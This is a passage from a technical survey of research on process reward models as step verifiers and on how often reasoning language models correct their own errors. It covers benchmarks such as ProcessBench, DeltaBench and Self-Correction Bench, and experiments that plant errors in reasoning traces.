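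An 80% catch rate is also optimistic for many PRMs. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a 7-billion-parameter PRM using only the correctness of final answers. On ProcessBench, the PRM identifies the first wrong step in 51.2% of flawed grade-school solutions but only 11.3% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions. It also wrongly flags 8.3% of correct grade-school solutions and 15.4% of correct Omni-MATH solutions. The catch rates somewhat understate how useful the PRM would be in a resampling loop, because a flag one step too early would still remove the error. But a verifier like this would still leave most errors in hard problems uncorrected.

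### How small scoring errors compound

In the false-alarm example, the verifier only accepts or rejects steps. Many systems instead use its scores to make the generator more likely to take steps that score well. Rohatgi and colleagues show that small errors in such scores can build up over a long output. For tasks with right and wrong answers, they define the true value of a prefix as the probability that the generator will reach a correct answer if it continues from there. Sampling each step in proportion to its probability under the generator times the true value of the prefix it leads to gives exactly the generator's own distribution with the wrong answers removed.

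In their example, a generator writes *a*, *b* and *c* equally often, and any string without *c* is acceptable. The verifier's only error is to overrate strings ending in *a* by, say, 10%. The sampler then writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This bias is hard to notice over 100 letters, but over 10,000 it produces about 5,240 *a*'s. A correct sampler would produce 5,000, give or take 50, so the two samplers' outputs barely overlap. In general, a relative error of ε distorts the output distribution by an amount that grows with ε√H, where H is the length, until the distortion is nearly total.

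All of these strings still avoid c, so they are correct but less varied than they should be. In a second example, which is closer to the problem of locating errors, the verifier's score arrives one step late, so it reflects the previous step and doesn't help choose the current one. A sampler that only moves forward does no better than it would without a verifier, but one that can go back could use the late score to undo the previous step.

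Their algorithm, VGB, turns generation into a random walk among prefixes. On each turn it stays put half the time and otherwise adds a step or erases the last one. The weight for adding a step is the generator's probability for that step times the score of the longer prefix, and the weight for erasing is the score of the current prefix. Suppose the current prefix scores 0.6 and the generator offers two next steps, one with probability 0.7 and score 0.2, the other with probability 0.3 and score 0.9. The weights are 0.6 for going back and 0.14 and 0.27 for the two next steps, so when the walk moves, it goes back 59% of the time. With accurate scores this figure would be 50%, because the value of a prefix is the average value of its continuations, weighted by their probabilities. Here the walk goes back more often because that average is 0.41, lower than the current prefix's score of 0.6.

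The same score determines how often the walk enters a prefix and how often it backs out. An inflated score therefore raises both rates, and over a long walk the two effects cancel. The walk then weights each finished output by the generator's probability times its final score, regardless of the partial scores.

The guarantee assumes that the verifier scores finished outputs exactly and that every partial score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. Ignoring logarithmic factors in H, the walk takes about H²(1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ) moves. It ends at a finished output with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), and one repeats it until it does. The distribution of these outputs differs from the correct one by at most δ in total variation, meaning that no event's probability is off by more than δ. Including the repeats, the work grows roughly as H³, or as H² in a modified version.

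The condition on partial scores excludes many of the errors PRMs make in practice. Suppose a plausible wrong step leaves a 1% chance of success and a PRM scores it at 0.9. Then 1 + ε is at least 90, and the factor (1 + ε)⁴ exceeds 65 million. If the PRM gives a score of 0 to a prefix that could have succeeded, no finite ε satisfies the condition. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for scores that are accurate only on average. Most good outputs then keep a reasonable share of the probability, but the number of moves in the bound grows as H⁵.

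Exact checks matter here too, because no method can reach the correct distribution if the final score is also approximate, though VGB still keeps the errors from growing with length. The theory therefore supports using a learned scorer to guide the search and an exact check to decide what counts as finished. The experiments are small and cover bracket strings, Python test cases from a half-billion-parameter model, and English sentences without the letter "e". VGB generally matched the target distributions better than forward-only sampling, but it usually used more computation.

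A parallel alternative is the particle filter, which Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyze in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*. It extends N partial traces by one step each, scores them, and uses the scores to draw the next N from this pool, so promising traces get copied and weak ones disappear. The team proves an error bound that scales as H/√N, where H is the trace length, so doubling the length takes four times as many traces to keep the same bound. The scores need to be accurate only on average. They also prove that no such method can work at every length with a fixed number of traces unless it looks ahead. With a small Qwen2.5 model, a 7-billion-parameter PRM and 32 traces, the filter did at least as well as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On ten problems the team examined closely, making the PRM's scores less faithful to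 the true values often raised accuracy. They suspect that exaggerated scores remove wrong traces more effectively, even if they also remove some good ones. A theory about matching a distribution may not be the right guide when a single correct answer is enough.

### Errors that the trace takes back

The main objection to using PRMs on reasoning models is that PRMs usually treat one wrong step as invalidating the rest of the chain, and so miss recoveries. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* tests this on the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. PRMs were especially poor at predicting that these answers were right, and the 7-billion-parameter PRMs did worse than the 1.5-billion ones. The paper treats these solutions as recoveries, but many may have reached the right answer by luck, since ordinary Qwen and Llama models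 wrote them. A PRM should reject a flawed derivation that gets the right answer by luck. The experiment shows that PRMs mispredict outcomes in these cases, but not how often they penalize genuine corrections.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) replies in an appendix by representing the reasoning at any moment as a graph whose nodes are premises and conclusions, with an arrow from each claim to those the model derived from it. A correction deletes nodes, and the PRM then scores only the remaining claims, written out as an ordinary sequence. In the algebra example, step 3 adds the false equation 5x = 6x + 14, and step 4 adds x = −14, which depends on it. When the model redoes the expansion in step 6, 5x = 6x − 14 replaces both nodes. The estimated probability of error should jump at step 3 and fall at step 6, so the PRM can credit the correction.

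The paper doesn't test this proposal, and building the graph is the difficult part. The graph-builder has to read a long, untidy trace and decide which claims the model has withdrawn, which is hard because models often drop an idea without saying so. If it deletes a false claim that later steps still rely on, the PRM will approve an incomplete argument. If the graph-builder is a language model, it may also repeat the generator's misreading.

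The objection is weaker when the verifier checks each step as it appears. Step 3 is wrong, so rejecting it at once is correct. But the model might have recovered from the error anyway, so the rejection may save tokens rather than improve accuracy. Steps that are wrong on purpose are a more serious problem. A model may try x = 5 to see what goes wrong, or assume the opposite of what it wants to prove, and a verifier that deletes such steps would block a legitimate method.

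### Reward models outside mathematics

Most PRMs are trained on mathematics, where steps are relatively easy to mark right or wrong. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* uses best-of-n to compare four kinds of reward model on ten-option multiple-choice questions from 14 domains, including law, health and physics. Two are PRMs and two are outcome reward models, which judge a solution as a whole. In each pair, one model outputs only a score, and the other, a "generative" model, writes a critique before its verdict.

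On mathematics, the results matched earlier work. The score-only PRM did better than the score-only outcome model, and the generative models did better than both. Across the 14 domains, the two score-only models performed about equally, and the generative PRM was not competitive. The generative outcome model was the best overall.

Solution length is part of the paper's explanation. A PRM has to judge many steps correctly, so its chance of making at least one mistake grows with the number of steps. Under the paper's assumptions, a PRM's expected squared error (on a log scale) grows at least in proportion to length, while an outcome model's stays bounded. The data support this mainly for the generative PRM. Across domains, its advantage over majority voting shrank as solutions got longer (correlation −0.61), but the correlation for the score-only PRM was only −0.06.

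The training data may also explain the generative PRM's weak result. The researchers kept a critique only if its verdicts agreed with the labels. A critique that judges every step is more likely to disagree somewhere, so this filter removed many of the long solutions from the generative PRM's training set. That left about 94,000 critiques, compared with 172,000 for the outcome model. The filter may therefore have contributed as much to the weak result as step-by-step checking did.

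*The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a 4-billion-parameter PRM on step labels from the same 14 domains. The PRM located the first error in 77.1% of flawed traces but accepted only 36.4% of sound ones. In a resampling loop, nearly two-thirds of sound traces would therefore trigger at least one needless rollback. These labels are also machine-made, however, so some traces labeled sound may contain errors that the PRM correctly flagged.

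In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results from turning reasoning models into verifiers. They fine-tuned smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on 1,000 written critiques of mathematical solutions, keeping only critiques that agreed with human step labels. They compared the reasoning verifier with a score-only PRM built on the same base model and trained on about 712,000 step labels. On subjects neither had trained on, the reasoning verifier did better by 8 points on 86 graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5 points on 200 programming problems. The physics gap is only about seven questions, so that result is fragile.

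The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Khalifa and colleagues compared two kinds of PRM and did not include an outcome model. Their results suggest that a PRM transfers better if it reasons before it judges and is trained on clean labels. They don't show that judging steps beats judging whole solutions outside mathematics. The 14-domain comparison favors judging whole solutions when the task is to pick among finished answers. But an outcome model's score doesn't show where to cut a trace, so a system that relies on one has to restart from the beginning.

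Reasoning verifiers also have drawbacks. Khalifa and colleagues report that the scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to adjust the cut-off. Critiques were typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, so checking after every step could easily use more tokens than writing the trace. Once the verifier has marked one step incorrect, it also becomes more likely to mark later steps incorrect. A loop that acts on the first flag deletes those later steps anyway, but when a verifier reads a finished trace, this tendency would make a successful correction harder to recognize.

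## How often models correct their own wrong answers as they reason

The accuracy an outside verifier can add depends partly on how many mistakes a reasoning model already corrects on its own. Several groups have tried to measure this self-correction by reading finished traces and recording what changed after the model reconsidered.

### What happens after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The problems came from five mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC (an easier American contest), Olympiad Bench and MATH-500. A separate language model listed the candidate answers in each trace, which are all the lines that state an answer or a value one trivial step away from it. A program marked each candidate right or wrong. The text between one candidate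 and the next counts as one reflection. In the earlier algebra example, x = −14 is the first candidate and x = 14 is the second, so the text between them is a corrective reflection.

Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The rest replaced one wrong answer with another or a right answer with a wrong one. Reasoning after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens (15% to 41% when calculated from the paper's token counts) and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

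The models also reflected most on the datasets where their first answers were most often right. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, gave an average of 6.3 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500, where 95% of its first answers were right. It averaged 3.0 on AIME 2025, where 86% were right.

### The share of wrong answers that models repair

The 2% figure makes self-correction look rarer than it is, because a reflection can be corrective only if the answer before it is wrong. DeepSeek-R1-0528 produced about 11,000 reflections, but only about 420 of its first answers were wrong. Even if it had corrected every one of them and then kept the right answer, less than 4% of its reflections would have been corrective.

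A more informative measure is the net repair rate, which divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong. If a share f of first answers and a share g of final answers are right, the rate is (g − f)/(1 − f). DeepSeek-R1-0528's average accuracy rose from 89.1% on first answers to 90.6% on final answers, so its net repair rate was 1.5/10.9, or about 14%. The model may have repaired more than 14% of its wrong first answers, because the net rate subtracts right answers that turned wrong.

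The table gives net repair rates in percent, calculated from the accuracies that Kang and colleagues report. The last column uses each model's average accuracy over the five benchmarks.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | Olympiad Bench | MATH-500 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 0 | 8 | 0 | 23 | 45 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −3 | 2 | 12 | 13 | 38 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 17 | 29 | 7 |
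| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 9 | 14 | 28 | 67 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 7 | 8 | −29 | 12 | 34 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 | 10 | 18 | 18 | 33 | 15 |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 28 | 50 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4 | 3 | −17 | 19 | 67 | 14 |

Overall, then, reflection after the first answer repaired a net 7% to 19% of wrong answers. The rate was much higher on MATH-500 than on either AIME contest, where it never exceeded 10%. A likely reason is that a wrong answer to an easy problem is often a slip, which a second look can catch, while a wrong answer to a hard problem may be the best the model can do. (The AMC rates are erratic because they rest on few errors. DeepSeek-R1-0528 got only about 12 first answers wrong there.)

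The MATH-500 rates may be too high. If the extractor mistook an intermediate value for an answer, the model's real first answer would have looked like a correction. People who checked 426 of the extracted candidates rejected 6%, which is about as large as the share of first answers that the better models got wrong on MATH-500.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, also found low repair rates. They compared the first full solution in a trace with the later ones, using five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Later solutions fixed 5% to 8% of wrong first solutions on AIME 2025 and 1% to 4% on GPQA-Diamond. These rates are recalculated from the paper's percentages, which leave out cases where the first and later solutions were both right.

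None of the models in these two studies came out in 2026. A stronger model would get more first answers right, which would lower the share of corrective reflections even if it were better at repairing errors. The 2% figure is therefore a poor guide to newer models, whose net repair rates would have to be measured separately.

### Stopping at the first answer

Jiang and colleagues go further and argue that later solutions do harm. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, 15.5% of the cases they count went from right to wrong and only 5.4% from wrong to right. If those changes had carried through to the final answer, stopping after the first solution would have raised the model's accuracy from 61% to about 65%.

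The paper's early-stopping results suggest only that the first solution is about as good as what follows, though its subtitle says the first is the best. In one test, Qwen3-8B scored 61.3% when a program ended its reasoning early and did nothing else. Across seven models and five benchmarks, early stopping alone never changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points. Later solutions may contain many errors, but these evidently seldom decide the model's final answer.

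Kang and colleagues got a different result when they stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer. Its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and its output became 30% shorter. This 3.8-point loss is close to the 3.5 points the model gained after its first answer in the observational data, so the later reflections probably caused that gain. When they let the model continue to a third candidate on problems where a small classifier predicted a benefit, accuracy was 81.8% and output was 24.5% shorter than without early stopping.

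The stopping rules may explain the difference. Kang and colleagues stopped as soon as an answer appeared. Jiang and colleagues repeatedly interrupted the model and prompted it for its current answer 48 times, using four different prompts. They stopped only if the same answer reached 60% under all four prompts. On AIME 2025, this rule cut Qwen3-8B's tokens by 45% without reducing accuracy. Continued reflection may therefore be useful mainly when the model's answer hasn't settled. The model doesn't detect this well by itself, since it reflects most on easy problems, but an outside program can detect it by sampling answers.

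### Corrections before the first answer

Kang and colleagues start counting only once the model has an answer. If the model in the algebra example had noticed the sign error after step 3, before solving for x, their method would have recorded a correct first answer and no correction.

This leaves out the reasoning before the first candidate answer, which is a large part of the trace. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote an average of 9,232 tokens before its first candidate answer and 3,450 after it. The 14% net repair rate therefore describes errors that remained after a long stretch of reasoning in which the model could already have backtracked many times. These errors are probably harder to repair than the ones it caught earlier.

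Jiang and colleagues used a labeling procedure based on OpenAI's o1 to mark the errors in Qwen3-8B's traces and group each one with the errors that followed from it. First solutions on MATH-500 averaged 3.9 groups with 5.6 errors per group, or roughly 20 errors, yet the model solves about 96% of these problems. Either the labeler flagged many harmless steps or the model recovered from most of its errors before answering. The paper doesn't establish how much each contributes.

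In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) hired graduates in several disciplines to label each section of the 1,236 long traces in their *DeltaBench* dataset. The traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and covered mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The annotators judged 30% to 40% of reflections valid and about 68% useless. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest share of valid reflections, and all the models did better in mathematics than in the other subjects.

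These percentages are far above 2% mainly because they measure something different. A reflection that fixes a slip halfway through a derivation can be valid here, but Kang and colleagues would not have counted it. A sound check that changes nothing may also qualify, because the annotators recorded whether a reflection was correct. Screening also affected the percentages. He and colleagues selected outputs that probably contained errors, which left more to correct but probably also removed traces in which the model had corrected itself and finished with a right answer. Because the percentages are shares of reflections, they don't show how many errors passed without any reflection.

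Outside judges also did poorly on these traces. The best, GPT-4-turbo, reached an F1 of 40.8 at finding the wrong sections, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM reached 29.2. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored below the small non-reasoning model GPT-4o-mini. On ProcessBench, by contrast, Feng and colleagues found that reasoning models scored above 80. The two benchmarks' scores are not directly comparable, since a judge on DeltaBench has to find every wrong section, but the gap suggests that success on short, tidy solutions doesn't carry over to long traces. So even if a reasoning model leaves most of its wrong answers uncorrected, a general-purpose judge or an existing PRM may not find the errors either.

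DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower when judging its own traces than when judging other models' traces. This fits the self-correction blind spot, although its own traces may also have contained errors that were harder to find.

### What training on reflections improves

Models trained on traces full of reflection do better, but it is not obvious why if reflection after an answer corrects so little. To investigate, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on traces cut to different lengths. They started with traces that reached the right answer and stated it more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting the traces at a different candidate answer for each set, from the first to the sixth, and had the original model write the endings. Each set contained 28 million tokens, so the sets with longer traces covered fewer problems (3,405 for cuts at the sixth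 candidate and 6,754 for cuts at the first).

The models learned more from the longer traces. With traces from Qwen3-8B, cutting at the sixth candidate answer instead of the first raised accuracy by an average of 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this, and later corrections for 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, corrections contributed more, 1.15 points of a 3.8-point gain.

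These traces mostly repeat a right answer, so they contain few corrections to learn from. In a second experiment, the team used two traces for each of about 6,000 problems, one with a corrective reflection and one that only confirmed a right answer. They varied the share of problems for which the training set used the corrective trace, from none to all. As that share rose, the chance that a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one showed no upward trend. It stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for the Llama model and between 3.6% and 4.6% for the Qwen model.

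The team found a similar pattern when it compared two open models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the first answer rose by 7.7 points, and the contribution of later reflections rose by 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

This is evidence against the idea that outcome rewards mainly teach a model to correct wrong answers it has already stated. It is weaker evidence about backtracking in general, because a model's first answers can improve either because it makes fewer mistakes or because it corrects more of them before answering. In the fine-tuning experiment, the number of tokens before the first answer barely changed, which is slight evidence against extra checking before that answer. Kang and colleagues suggest instead that long traces expose the model to more ways of solving each problem.

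### Why traces that change course score worse

Another approach is to compare traces that change course with traces that don't. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) labeled over a million traces for this comparison. Most came from three small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers trained with reinforcement learning and tested at regular intervals. The tasks were MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid. A trace contained a "shift" if it used a phrase such as "wait" and GPT-4o judged that it then materially revised its plan.

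Shifts in reasoning occurred in 6.31% of traces. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 2.6% in traces with a shift and 16.4% in traces without one. The paper concludes that these shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning rather than a mechanism for self-correction.

Much of that gap comes from pooling the three tasks. By the paper's counts, about 83% of the shifted traces were attempts at Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, with or without a shift. On MATH-500 alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. On the crosswords, accuracy was higher with a shift (20.1%) than without (9.6%), but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for the clue.

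Difficulty also varies within a task. Hard problems produce both more wrong answers and more changes of plan, so the two can be correlated even if changing the plan does no harm. The researchers therefore ran a regression that gives each problem its own baseline, which amounts to comparing different attempts at the same problem. The gap on MATH-500 shrank from 18 points to 8. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it shrank from 38 points to 8. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain because separate regressions for the smaller model at three low sampling temperatures estimated it at about 1 point or less.

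Even with a perfect control for difficulty, comparing attempts in which a model changes course with those in which it doesn't would be misleading, because there is more reason to change course when an attempt is already going badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 100 attempts at one problem. In 60 of them it makes no early mistake and doesn't change course, and 54 of these end in the right answer. In the other 40 it makes an early mistake. It changes course in 10 of those and gets 3 right, and carries on in the other 30 and gets 1 right. Changing course therefore raises the chance of recovery from 3% to 30%. Yet across all 100 attempts, accuracy is 30% when the model changes course and 61% when it doesn't, which makes changing course look harmful.

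The study offers weak evidence of this effect. Among the fifth of MATH-500 traces in which the model was most uncertain about its next words, the raw gap was 7 points, compared with 23 points in the rest, and the adjusted effect was indistinguishable from zero. Shifts look less harmful when compared with attempts that were also going badly. Measuring the effect of shifts properly requires knowing that both groups of traces contain the same error, so some experiments plant one.

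The definition of a formal "Aha!" moment is even stricter. All earlier versions of the model must have nearly always failed on the problem and seldom shifted, and traces with a shift must now do better than average. Only 1.79% of samples met this definition. It is meant to detect abilities that appear suddenly during training, so it excludes any problem on which the model was already correcting itself regularly.

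### Why DeepSeek-R1 appears to shift so rarely

The study also tested the original DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, but the figures it reports conflict. The main text puts the share of traces with a shift between 0% and 0.25%, while two tables put it near 5%. The more detailed table lists 188, 207, 204 and 194 shifted traces at four sampling temperatures, a total of 793 out of 16,000, or 4.96%, and the summary table gives the same percentage. The range in the main text is therefore probably a mistake.

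Even 5% is surprisingly low for a model known for writing "wait", and the definition of a shift partly explains it. GPT-4o defaulted to "no shift" in uncertain cases, and the instructions for the human annotators who checked its labels excluded small fixes to arithmetic or algebra, which would rule out the corrected sign in the algebra example. People also found the distinction difficult. GPT-4o matched the majority of the annotators on 18 of 20 test items, but two annotators agreed with each other only about 70% of the time.

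Length probably matters more. The prompt told models to use no more than 750 tokens, and the labeling program kept only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, or roughly 1,000 tokens. In Kang and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote an average of 2,241 tokens on MATH-500 before giving any answer. If the original model tried to reason at a similar length, GPT-4o would have missed most of its backtracking.

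The accuracy figures also suggest that DeepSeek-R1 was not working normally. It solved about 53% of the MATH-500 problems under these conditions, while Jiang and colleagues report 97.2% on the same benchmark. The small models were limited to 750 tokens per answer during training on mathematics, so they too had little room to try one approach, reject it and complete another. Training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 only from 31% to 35%. The million traces are therefore mostly evidence about short chains of thought from weak models.

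### Prompting the model to look again

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested what happens when a program forces the model to reconsider. After each attempt, they queried the model again with the same settings and added a sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points. On the crosswords the gain was 0.45 points, and on Rush Hour it was negligible.

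Out of 320,000 pairs, the second pass changed 50,574 answers from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy rose only because two-thirds of the first answers were wrong. If those rates also held for a model that got 90% of its first answers right, the second pass would cut its accuracy to about 72%.

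A second sample from the original prompt has the same expected accuracy as the first, so replacing the first answer with it would not improve accuracy on average. The added sentence, or something else about the second query, must therefore account for the gain. The study didn't test a neutral second prompt, so the gain may not come from finding errors. The second query may, for instance, have helped a small model finish within the token limit or put its answer in the required format.

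The study also doesn't show that reconsidering is the best use of a second attempt. The researchers had eight attempts at each problem but don't report what a majority vote over them would have scored. Another fair comparison would be to have a checker choose between two plain samples.

The effect also depends on the model. In smaller tests on MATH-500, the second pass raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 6.0 points but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B by 4.2.

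Asking for a second pass only when the model seems uncertain might avoid some of the damage, though the evidence is mixed. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 15.4 points on MATH-500 in the most uncertain fifth of cases and 5.8 points in the rest. But the uncertain cases also started with more wrong answers, and a regression that controlled for this showed no significant link between uncertainty and success on the second pass. The link was strong in a separate test with three other prompts.

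Timing may also matter. Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts into Qwen3-8B's traces that pointed out an error from the first fifth of the reasoning. When the model was still working on its first solution, it genuinely corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. During later solutions, it did so in only about 5%. In 64.2% of the later cases it made what the paper calls a fake correction, changing the wording while still relying on the error, and in 31.1% it made no correction. The errors still present at that stage may have been harder ones, but the size of the drop suggests that an outside warning works much better before the model has built on the mistake. The prompts left the faulty text in the context, so the experiment doesn't test whether deleting it would have helped.

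## What models do with an error planted in their own reasoning

Researchers can plant an error by writing a wrong step into a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. Unlike with a finished trace, they know in advance what the error is and where it is, so they can check separately whether the model expresses doubt, identifies the planted step and reaches the right answer. Every attempt also contains the same error, which makes the comparison fairer than d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's.

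However, a planted error may not resemble one the model would make. A model that reads "3 + 4 = 6" in its own trace can easily compute the right sum, whereas its real errors often come from a misreading or a gap in its knowledge. Researchers also tend to plant errors in problems the model can already solve, so that they can attribute a wrong answer to the error. Both choices make recovery easier than in ordinary use.

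### The same error as one's own and as someone else's

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured the self-correction blind spot by placing each error both in the user's message and in the model's own reply. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model continues a reply that already begins with "The answer is 3." The two versions differ only in the position of the marker that opens the model's turn. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user but ends its own reply without correcting the error.

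The blind-spot rate is 1 − m/u, where u is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer after an error in the user's message, and m is the share after the same error in its own reply. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a rate of 65%. Dividing by u distinguishes failing to use the skill of correcting errors from lacking it, because a model that fails equally often in both places gets a rate of 0.

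The test has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, 1,313 grade-school solutions into which GPT-4.1 wrote an error, and 448 solutions with genuine errors by language models. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind-spot rate averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the rate by 89.3%, which would bring the average to about 7%. "Wait" contains no information about the error, so these models evidently could correct, in their own replies, most of the errors that they could correct for a user. However, the result covers only replies that contain an error. A prompt to reconsider can make correct replies worse, as the second pass did in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's study.

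Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five datasets used to train ordinary chat models, the median example contains no correction markers such as "wait" or "however". In two large sets of reasoning traces, the median example contains 30 and 170 markers, respectively. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76.0%, even though over 98% of the traces were not about mathematics and most of the test was.

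### Reasoning models and real errors

Reasoning models had blind-spot rates near zero. Some had negative rates, which means they recovered more often from their own errors than from the user's. The table gives the percentage of cases, averaged over the three datasets, in which a model reached the right answer after an error in its own reply. For each Qwen3 model, the first column gives the result with thinking mode off, and the last column gives the result with it on.

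| Model | Without reasoning | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 / DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| phi-4 / phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7 | 86.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.4 | 86.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8 | 85.6 | 87.6 |

Reasoning training helps models handle these errors in large part by teaching them to reconsider. Models can learn this habit through reinforcement learning or through supervised training on another model's traces. Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces had blind spots 84.1% smaller on average than those of the models they were compared with.

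A model can have a low blind-spot rate and still leave many errors uncorrected. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way had a blind-spot rate of 0.5%, but on the solutions with genuine errors it recovered from only 49.1% of the user's errors and 48.9% of its own. (Tsui limited replies to 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, but reports that the findings were robust to this choice.) An outside verifier could therefore be useful even to a model with no blind spot.

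Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. Here m is zero by construction, so the formula is uninformative, and the test measures only how many of these errors a model catches when they appear in a user's message. The models caught 4.3% to 10.8%, so they had the knowledge to catch those errors. They may be unable to recognize the rest, or may need a stronger prompt to do so. The 64.5% figure is for planted errors, and Tsui warns against reading it as a failure rate in ordinary use.

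### Corrections that never appear in the trace

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted errors at the start of reasoning traces. For each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K (grade-school word problems), GPT-5 wrote the opening of a trace and stopped just after an arithmetic slip. A reasoning model then continued the trace and wrote a final response.

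In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She uses 3 for breakfast and 4 for muffins, then sells the rest for $2 each. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces was given an opening to its reasoning that added 3 and 4 to get 6. It continued from there, calculated that 10 eggs were left and ended its reasoning at $20. In the response that followed, it wrote that 3 + 4 = 7, that 9 eggs were left and that she makes $18, without mentioning the change.

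Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction. It occurred in 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases for three such DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, and in 41% to 59% of MATH-500 cases. Open correction within the trace was rare on GSM8K, at under 6%. Qwen3-4B behaved differently: it corrected the error openly in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH-500 cases, with hidden correction in another 20.1% on GSM8K. (For MATH-500, the main text reports 10.8% hidden correction and an appendix table 5.8%.)

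The team's explanation is that the model detects the error internally without writing about it. A simpler possibility is that the model solves the problem again while writing the response, without ever detecting the error. The team tried to rule this out by hiding the question, so that only the faulty trace remained. The 32-billion-parameter model still recovered in 66.8% of GSM8K cases, compared with 74.0% when it could see the question. But in the team's example, the trace contains the numbers 16, 3, 4 and 2, which are enough to redo the sum. When the team ended the reasoning immediately after the error, the same model answered 80.1% of the GSM8K problems correctly, so it could clearly do most of the solving while writing the response.

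On easy problems such as those in GSM8K, a model's written steps seem to have little influence on its answer, so an error in them does little harm. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in correct chains of thought and had a model continue from there. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B, which is not a reasoning model. On GSM8K, it reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 94.5% of cases, openly corrected the error in 1.6% and followed it to a wrong answer in 3.9%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it followed the error in 40.9%. The type of error was not the main reason for the difference. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers, the model still followed the error in 64.5% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic problems, about 16 times the GSM8K rate.

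Hidden correction was also rare when Phan and colleagues planted no error. When an ordinary trace reached a wrong conclusion, the final response was right in 0% to 11% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark (calculated from their table). On GSM8K, the 14-billion-parameter distilled model silently recovered from 77% of planted errors but from only about 7% of its own wrong conclusions. Ordinary wrong traces come disproportionately from problems that are hard for the model, where a second attempt is also likely to fail.

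### What hidden correction does to counts and verifiers

Counting only the visible backtracks in the distilled models' GSM8K traces would miss at least nine in ten recoveries from planted errors and make the models look far more fragile than they are. Comparing each trace's conclusion with the final answer would reveal these hidden recoveries, because the correction appears in the response. The count would change little for traces without planted errors, where hidden recoveries made up at most 1.9% of all the problems Phan and colleagues tested.

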